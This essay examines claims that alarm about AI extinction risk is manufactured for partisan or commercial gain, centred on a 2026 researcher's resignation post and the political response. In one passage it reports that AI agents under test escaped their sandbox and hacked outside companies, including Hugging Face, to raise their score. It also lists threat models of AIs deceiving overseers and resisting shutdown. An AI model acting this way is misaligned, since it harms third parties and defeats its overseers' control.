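# Accusations that fear of AI is manufactured for political or commercial gain: the arguments and the evidence

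## The accusation and the events behind it

AI safety advocates are people and groups who argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm and press for research, rules or a slowdown. Some are academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Others run nonprofits, and many work at the companies that build the technology, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics call them "doomers", and since at least 2023 some have accused them of manufacturing fear for political or commercial gain. Much of the suspicion stems from advocates working at AI companies. The accusation peaked in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, published a resignation post that passed 100 million views eight weeks before the US midterm elections.

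### What the advocates claim, and what others dispute

The most serious claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the ways advocates fear this could happen. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. AI could also begin improving AI faster than anyone can follow, which the field calls recursive self-improvement, until systems become too capable for their makers to control. The fear of losing control stems from misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher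 at Anthropic, who wrote that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Advocates often put odds on catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a less specific outcome than extinction. These are personal judgments, not estimates based on past cases, and surveys add little support. The group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022. By Nolan's account, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specified loss of human control. Adding that condition cannot make the outcome more likely, so such figures are probably a better guide to how worried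 people are than to the odds.

People disagree less about today's systems than the headlines suggest. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and whose estimate of extinction risk made news in September 2026, also rates the risk from current models as low. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

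The real dispute is about future risks. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was months away. People who accept the danger still disagree about the remedy, because a laboratory or country that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful one.

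### Four accusations

A critic who says that the fear is manufactured may mean any of four things.

The partisan accusation is that advocates, or the politicians and media who promote them, raise the alarm about AI to win votes, which in 2026 meant votes for Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* noted that anger over data centres, electricity bills and jobs had already made AI a central issue in the midterms. A campaign could therefore draw on existing anger. President Donald Trump dismissed the dangers as a "hoax", alleging deception without saying who profits from it.

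The accusation against companies comes in two versions. The first is that AI firms use fear as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful, and investors pay for power. The second is that the firms want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve their own interests, for example by burdening smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported critics making both charges at once. Fear works as advertising if it gets attention, but capture requires lawmakers to pass a law that favors the firms.

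The network accusation is that a small circle of donors pays for the institutes, campaigns and commentary, and so makes a minority view look like a consensus. Many of the donors critics have in mind belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

Critics can call fear of AI a moral panic without claiming that anyone planned it. Sociologists use the term for a surge of public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat, and everyone who spreads the alarm may be honest. A related idea is the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies this idea to the Coxon episode and adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

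Critics seldom separate these accusations. In May 2023 the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz remarked that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just published a warning about extinction, had opaque funding, and speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. He was combining the network accusation with the company accusation. Within two days of Coxon's post, The Daily Wire (2026) combined the accusation of panic with that of a plot, referring to "AI hysteria" and suggesting that a few people gain from it.

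The charge is hard to test because it combines claims that need different evidence. Grant records don't show whether a party gained votes, and a company's lobbying doesn't show whether the public has overreacted. The claim that the alarm is excessive is especially hard to test because it depends on an estimate of the threat, which is itself in dispute.

### Coordination, sincerity and truth

The accusation raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others: whether the message was coordinated, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the speaker's claim about AI is true.

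Coordination means planning, open or hidden, between speakers, publicists, funders or media. A petition is always coordinated, but its signers may believe every word. Inauthentic amplification is more damaging, and involves using fake accounts, hidden payment or disguised sponsors to make a message look more popular than it is. Evidence of coordination is not evidence of inauthentic amplification, though it is often presented that way.

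Neither a speaker's sincerity nor their financial interest settles whether a warning is true. Large numbers of honest people can be wrong about the future for years, and someone who sells smoke alarms can be right about a fire. The accusation against companies is especially hard to settle because showing that a speaker is sincere doesn't refute it. An employee may believe in the danger while the employer finds that belief useful. A critic who holds this view has an argument about why the public hears the warning so often, but not about whether to believe it.

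### From the open letters to the Hugging Face incident

The modern argument dates from two public statements in 2023. In March, Musk and many others called for a voluntary six-month pause in AI development. Executives of the major AI companies did not sign, and Musk was soon reported to be backing a ChatGPT competitor, which hurt the letter's reputation. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. This time the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, though leaders from Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers.

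The accusation appeared the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) included Kantrowitz's remark about funding and a line from the paper's own columnist Brian Merchant. Merchant had written that for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The accusation against AI companies therefore predates the Coxon post by more than three years and was not invented for the 2026 election.

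The accusation reached the White House in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay describing himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee's *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). On 14 October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

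Events in the summer of 2026 gave the advocates something more concrete to cite than essays. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into outside companies. The best known was Hugging Face, which Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) describes as a digital repository of AI technology. The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and reported it to law enforcement, before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, so this alarm,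 unlike most, did not depend on an AI company's claims about its own product.

A week later, on 28 July, staff at several competing laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan stressed this distinction in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but later coverage tended to omit it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Press counts differ because the list kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 names on the first day, and The Next Web gives roughly 1,400 by September.

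The letter was openly coordinated. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. The letter also had narrower support than the famous names suggest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) reproduced a tally from the evening of 28 July that compared signatures with LinkedIn's staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The others may have disagreed, been cautious or been too busy, and the tally doesn't distinguish between these reasons. But with so few signatures, the letter can't be described as the voice of the whole workforce.

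### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent about three years researching pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Some coverage wrongly reported that he had spent all three years at one laboratory. In the interview behind Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had been at Anthropic for just four months and had left before any of his equity there vested.

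He announced his resignation on X late on Tuesday 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, his two employers, was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. He predicted superhuman systems "that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. He asked researchers at the laboratories to consider whether to keep their heads down or to "call for different conditions".

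Coxon's most quoted sentence was that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The sentence describes what his colleagues believe. Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers confirmed that description by replying in agreement, and Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Millions of readers took the exchange as confirmation of the danger itself, which his colleagues' agreement could not establish. Coxon had also anticipated the accusation, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt".

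The post spread much faster than earlier warnings had. It passed 100 million views overnight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it at 142 million after about 36 hours, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million by 10 September. Some reports said 100 million people had seen it, but that is an overstatement, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours. Both figures come from Lichtenberg. Coxon's post drew about 25 times as many views as Leike's.

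The argument had hardly changed. Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023, several of them from far more senior people, and concluded that this one drew more attention because the public was already hostile to data centres. Critics suspected that the attention had been arranged. The Daily Wire complained that a "random guy" had appeared "out of nowhere" on nearly every television station.

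### The response in Washington and London

Politicians reacted within a day. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas and one of the loudest voices for beating China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell" and said that guardrails were needed. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he invited senators to a briefing the following week (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Cruz's reaction is more informative because Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, so the post prompted him to act without changing his mind. Cruz had no such record, although calling for "guardrails" committed him to very little.

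By 11 September a growing number of lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg. In Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), one House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency". But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in "one well-written tweet". Sacks demanded a halt to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing until someone had investigated the claims.

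On 9 September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute, so Coxon and Hubinger were only part of the reason for the exchange's urgency. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it might also help to keep people safer. A Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes his letter, in which he mentioned the claims of "marketing hype" ahead of Anthropic's listing but wrote that "either way, governments must now step in".

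The argument divided Republicans in the United States. On 18 September, Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, openly disagreeing with Trump's talk of a hoax. Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that other Republicans at the Capitol dismissed the same warnings as a money grab by companies they already distrusted.

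## The case that the alarm is a political campaign

By the weekend after Coxon's post, conservative commentators had settled on a partisan explanation for it. In *Obama and the Dems are suspiciously sounding the 'AI apocalypse' alarm*, a New York Post column of 13 September, Miranda Devine (2026) called it "convenient" that the scare had come to a head as midterm season began. A day later, the Fox Business host Larry Kudlow (2026) stated the charge in his headline, *The AI armageddon, like the climate hoax, is an election-year Democratic ruse*.

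The case combines two arguments. The first is that the alarm arrived when Democrats could use it in the election, which gave them a motive to promote it. The second, which David Sacks had been making since November 2025, is that a network funded by a few rich donors manufactures the alarm.

### The argument from timing

The historian and conservative columnist Victor Davis Hanson gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026). He writes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a little-known researcher resigned, Democrats "almost on cue" accused Trump of courting Armageddon. He argues that their older causes were losing force, so they needed "a new existential crisis to blame on Trump before the midterms". Including what other columnists added that month, the argument has three premises.

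1. *Incentive.* Democrats wanted the House back, and Trump was the industry's most prominent defender, so any fear of AI was a fear they could attach to the president. Sasha Stone (2026), in *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms*, added a target audience. Democrats need young voters to turn out, young voters are sceptical of AI, and selling them fear "might motivate them like nothing else".
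2. *Sequence.* Warnings about extinction had circulated for years without becoming the party's cause. Then, within about a week, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg, Hakeem Jeffries and Ro Khanna all took up the subject. Stone called it an "October surprise in September".
3. *Beneficiaries.* The gain goes mostly to one side. Josh Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, admired Trump's dismissal of the alarm and still predicted that it "won't help Republicans this November".

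Those who make this case conclude that the alarm broke out when it did because of the election, not because the danger had changed, and that politicians and friendly media picked up an old message because it had become useful. Their argument doesn't depend on Coxon being a liar or a Democrat. Stone concedes that "there is a genuine fear" about the speed of AI. Brianna Lyman (2026), in *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, a column for The Federalist, says of Coxon's warning, "Maybe it's true!"

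The columnists cite more than the timing. Lyman's main evidence is that leading Democrats all said much the same thing at once, which makes her suspect that "the talking points went out". In The Patriot Post's *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026), Douglas Andrews points to a reversal by Harris, who had called it "imperative" that the United States remain the global leader on AI but now wanted to slow the development of frontier AI. Andrews thinks nobody can hold both positions, and that Democrats' real fear was failing to retake the House on 3 November.

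Hanson's best evidence is how advocates who dislike Trump reacted to a restriction on AI. In June the administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and Fable 5, two models whose cybersecurity risks the company itself had publicised. These advocates objected, and Hanson asks in effect why people so afraid of these systems would oppose a restriction on them. But someone who fears that a model will escape its makers' control has no special reason to support a rule that restricts access by nationality. Hanson's point would be much stronger if the same advocates had backed a similar rule under a Democratic president.

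Hammer differs from the others in describing politicians who follow voters, and he gives Democrats no special role in starting the alarm. He thinks both parties are unpopular and have made AI a scapegoat, this year's "weaponized bogeyman". For example, he says data centres could cost the Republican Jon Husted a Senate seat in Ohio and could also hurt Cait Conley, a Democrat running for the House in New York.

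### What Obama, Trump and Bannon said

These columnists rely heavily on Obama's remarks. Stone wrote that Obama was "sending out word" that the whole party should put AI panic at the centre of its campaign. Obama had spoken on Thursday 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, at a private fundraiser with Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. According to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026), he said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous if nobody managed it. He urged Jeffries to develop a framework for a public conversation "once you are speaker", which means after the election. He did advise making AI a central issue, but for candidates in the 2028 presidential race.

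The critics are right that Obama's remarks had an electoral element. Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) draws on a transcript released by Obama's office and presents the remarks as advice to the party to campaign on AI. "I would talk about this," he said, and he went on to a plan for safety, the effect on children, and where job losses would hit. But the plan was mostly about ordinary harms, and his office published the remarks. Both facts count against the idea of a secret order to spread panic before November.

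Stone also overstates what Coxon wrote. In her column, Stone has Coxon saying that AI "will kill all humanity over the next few years", but Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could.

Trump's account of who was to blame changed overnight. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he told reporters that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", but also said that "we can put guardrails". The next day he posted six times on Truth Social. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him saying that a conspiracy was under way "against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report, reports that he called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and compared the alarm with the Russia investigation and the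 "Global Warming Scam". In a post that Andrews quotes, he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats".

Trump also asked, mockingly, when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question points to a problem for the partisan account. The loudest calls to slow down that weekend came from Amodei, Altman and Musk, none of whom was running for office. Musk is not a Democrat, and Altman had met Trump the week before on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas, according to ABC News. Anyone who argues that the alarm serves Democrats has to explain why these three joined in. Critics usually switch to a commercial motive, as Hammer does when he accuses Musk of seeking regulatory capture.

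Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, is the strongest counterexample to the view that alarm about AI is a left-wing cause. On 15 September he and Bernie Sanders both appeared at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, an all-day event meant to persuade Congress to move faster. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported that both men think unchecked AI is dangerous and Washington too slow to rein it in. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) gives their shared theme as "humans first", a weaker claim than Coxon's. Stone, who noticed the counterexample, attributed Bannon's position to concern about American workers losing their jobs, and called that concern valid. Bannon's position shows that alarm about AI crossed party lines, but it is weaker evidence that fear of extinction did.

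### How far the timing argument gets

The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence than it looks. US federal general elections are about 104 weeks apart, so an alarm raised at a random time has about a 1 in 13 chance of falling in the last eight weeks before one. That would be mildly suspicious if there had been only one alarm, but there were at least six prominent ones between 2023 and 2026: the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, Leike's departure in 2024, and Sharma's resignation, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's post in 2026. The chance that at least one of six randomly timed alarms falls in that window is about 38%.

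A critic could plausibly argue that Coxon's warning drew the most attention because an election was approaching. Reporters and candidates were looking for issues, and anger about data centres had already given them one. But the election would explain only the size of the audience, since the warning itself dated from 2023, when no midterm was near.

Evidence of a campaign, rather than opportunism, would have to show that Democrats or people working for them helped start the alarm or paid to amplify it. Contact between party operatives and Coxon before 8 September, or instructions to party figures written before the news broke, would be strong evidence. A memo of talking points sent afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because parties circulate such memos about every large story, including true ones.

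The statements Lyman quotes differ enough to suggest that any memo was not very detailed. Khanna wanted to ban self-improving AI and create a federal agency. Harris wanted safety standards and a treaty with China. Obama said that "we can't stuff AI back in a box" and asked for laws on safety, jobs and children. The statements addressed the same subject in the same week, but the timing had an obvious cause. Industry leaders had called for a slowdown "over the weekend", as Harris said at the start of her statement. Shared wording would point to a memo if several politicians had used an unusual phrase that had not already appeared in the news.

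The treaty also weakens Andrews's point about the reversal, because a country can slow down and keep its lead if its main rival slows down too. China might not honour such a deal, and Sacks told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". That is a serious objection to the policy, but it is not evidence of why Harris proposed it.

Several other observations count against the timing argument, though none of them is decisive.

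Andrews overstates things when he asks why Democrats worry "only now". The Biden administration had already issued an order on AI oversight, which Trump revoked at the start of his second term, as ABC News notes. Andrews's criticism of the call for a slowdown is stronger, since that does look new for Harris.

Republicans such as Cruz were also alarmed, and Hanson himself credits two Republican senators, John Kennedy and Josh Hawley, with proposing AI rules for years. Kennedy wants regulation, but he also said that "the Democrats clearly are trying to politicize this". Those positions are consistent, because parties can have an incentive to exploit a fear that nobody invented, as when they campaign on crime after a real murder.

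People outside the United States reacted too. RTL Today reported that the UN Security Council would meet on AI, that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had warned of "unprecedented risks", and that King Charles would host AI companies in Scotland. China's minister of state security also published a warning, though he worried that foreign powers would use AI to threaten China's social order. The news was enough to worry people who gained nothing from a Democratic House, but most of them were responding to the same American news, so their alarm isn't evidence of where it came from.

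A later column by Hanson also weakens the incentive premise. A month after saying in September that the left needed a new crisis, Hanson (2026), in *The deep midterms*, attributed Democratic confidence largely to history, noting that the president's party had increased its share of House seats in only three of 31 midterms since 1900. He added that pundits were pointing to Trump's approval rating, which was below 40% in most polls, petrol at $4.33 a gallon and the war with Iran. A party in that position would still like a larger majority, but it had less need of an invented apocalypse than the September column implied.

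Opponents of regulation had electoral incentives too. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The boom had also lifted the stock market, which slipped on 14 September at the prospect of a slower buildout. With a record to defend, Trump had an obvious reason to call the danger a hoax, whether or not it was one. Anyone who dismisses Obama's warning because of his motive would have to dismiss Trump's reassurance for the same reason.

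Trump's posts also did much to make the issue partisan. The day before them, the Associated Press reported that both Republicans and Democrats were distancing themselves from data centres. Voters may have been following the president, so any later gap between the parties is poor evidence that the alarm began as a Democratic project.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks starts from the observation that Americans distrust artificial intelligence even though it has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's explanation that the distrust is not organic and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for it with what Sacks called "propaganda money".

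He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. Her map contains hundreds, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. She traces much of their money to a small circle of effective altruist donors and puts the total above $1 billion. The donors she names are Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, is "by far" the largest funder. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the "inflated ecosystem" is "a top down one" rather than a grassroots movement.

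The supposed route from donor to voter begins with grants to institutes and think tanks. The institutes produce reports and open letters, and they employ people with titles whom journalists on deadline can call. Politicians read the coverage and hire from the same institutes. Basu notes that Sacks counts former Biden officials as part of the complex. In this account, the public then hears the same warning from a professor, a reporter and a senator and assumes they reached it independently, although the same few donors are behind all three.

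This last point is the strongest part of the argument, and it holds even if everyone involved is honest. A donor can make a minority opinion look like a consensus of experts by funding only people who already worry about extinction, without telling anyone what to say.

One common reply therefore doesn't fully answer Sacks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the landscape is "more fragmented and less sinister" than the map suggests, since groups can share a vocabulary without coordinating. Roytburg adds that the groups differ over policy: some want a pause, while Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These are good objections to the idea of a coordinated plot, but they are weaker against the claim that money decided which opinions had institutes to promote them.

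Sacks also claimed that the money had changed what the public believes. Grant records can show where the money went, but he would still have to show that the funded groups changed how journalists covered the danger, that politicians acted on what those groups supplied, and that voters changed their views as a result. For the last step, he offered a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

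The comparison is weak evidence because China and the United States also differ in press freedom, in recent economic growth and in many other ways that might shape how people feel about a new technology. A fairer test would compare many countries to see whether distrust is highest where the donors have spent the most. Equally deep distrust in a country the donors had ignored would be strong evidence against Sacks's claim, as would American distrust that began before the large grants.

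If the network had created the public's fear of AI, the public should be worrying about the same things as the network. Adelstein said in November 2025 that people were anxious about cheating, bias and job loss, "rather than existential risk". The local revolt against data centres fits his description, since it is about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. By September 2026 his reply was somewhat weaker, because Hammer could cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". The poll doesn't show whether institutes or a summer of alarming news had persuaded them.

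A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and expects enormous benefits from AI as well as unprecedented risks. A funder would say this whether or not the accusation were true. Andrew Keen, who interviewed Weiss-Blatt on the podcast *Keen On America*, doubted that there was an orchestrated "Panic Campaign" but came away admitting that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd". The notes to that episode name Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as one of the people driving the campaign. He is an odd example for an argument about grants, because a founder of OpenAI had little need of a charity's money to promote his opinions.

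A later version of the accusation involves no donors. Gainor (2026), in *The AI apocalypse is the media's latest scare campaign. Don't buy it*, a Fox News column of 1 October, blamed a "Fear Industrial Complex" of media, activists and politicians. These groups need no outside funding if fear already brings them audiences, followers or votes. This version is easier to believe but much harder to test, because there is no funding to trace.

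Basu reports that in the week of Coxon's post, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied both to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. The second motive is a commercial one for AI companies with cheap rivals and is unrelated to the House elections.

The two arguments fit together less well than this suggests. According to Weiss-Blatt, the network existed long before 2026, and one of its main donors went bankrupt in 2022. A long-standing network explains a steady supply of warnings, but not a sudden burst eight weeks before a vote. The election might explain the burst, but that would require evidence that the network timed its work to the campaign.

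The Pro-Human Assembly is the closest thing to such evidence from these weeks. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) identifies the organiser as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group that had issued 33 principles for a "pro-human movement" in March. An all-day event with a long list of speakers probably takes more than a week to arrange, so planning likely began before Coxon posted anything. An advocacy group was therefore campaigning under its own name in Washington in September. But it had invited Bannon, Trump's former strategist, which a campaign to elect Democrats would have little reason to do. A network that wanted AI rules from whoever won would have good reason to invite him.

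## The case that the alarm serves AI companies

Trump mockingly asked why the leaders of any industry would call for rules that could bankrupt them. One answer, which economists have given since the 1970s, is that a large company can gain from a rule that costs it a little if the rule costs its smaller rivals far more. Critics of the AI industry add that the warnings work as advertising, even if no new law is passed.

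### How a costly rule can pay

The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind the charge of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit rather than the public's. The gains from a favourable rule go to a few firms, which will spend heavily to get it, while millions of customers each lose too little to notice. Stigler listed control over the entry of new competitors among the favours an industry might want. He tested the idea on American limits on the weight of lorries in the 1930s, and found looser limits where farmers owned many lorries and where lorries were less of a threat to railways.

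In AI, the mechanism begins when a leading company warns of a danger that lawmakers cannot assess for themselves. The company then supports a remedy with a high fixed cost, such as licences, audits or compulsory testing. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. The expense forces some small rivals to close and keeps others from starting. The leading company gains only if the rule applies to these smaller rivals and the business it keeps as a result is worth more than its own compliance costs.

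Stigler's theory leaves out the campaigners who want the rule for its own sake. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for US regulators, added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they stopped legal sellers from competing for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups never had to meet.

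In Yandle's model, the place to look for the profiteer's influence is the details of the rule. One of his examples was a US clean-air law that in effect made new coal power stations install scrubbers, machines that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions would have given environmentalists the clean air they wanted, but the scrubber requirement also protected mines that produced high-sulphur coal.

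Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied the model to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by start-ups and free software. This version of the charge could be true even if most people raising the alarm are honest.

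In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning and invests in AI start-ups, worries most about harm to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block free competitors.

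Open-source developers have a particular reason to worry, because a rule could hurt them even if it cost them very little money. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a developer that has published the model's files can't. A law that held developers responsible for everything users did with a model would therefore be awkward for Anthropic but might end open releases.

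### What California's law does to small firms

The law behind Sacks's complaint was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

Two thresholds decide who must comply. The law applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Brookings puts the number of companies covered at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (Brookings also says that the computing threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which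 can't be right. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about a fifth of it.)

A small company could in principle cross the computing threshold without earning $500 million. It would then have to publish what the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls a transparency report. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, the report covers contact details, the release date, the languages and outputs a model supports, its intended uses and the limits on those uses. Most developers already document nearly all of this for their customers. Only the large companies must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

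SB 53 is badly designed as a way of burdening small rivals. A company that crosses its computing threshold is not small in the usual sense. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same computing figure and paired it with a training cost of more than $100 million. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

The lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and that OpenAI said only after it had passed that it could "live with it". The bill's sponsor was Encode, a group that campaigns for AI rules. Its opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, two trade groups that represent large technology companies. If SB 53 had been likely to protect the leading firms from competition, the others would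 have had the same reason as Anthropic to back it. In 2024 Anthropic had also asked California to weaken SB 1047 before giving that bill qualified support, which would be odd if it wanted the bill to burden its rivals.

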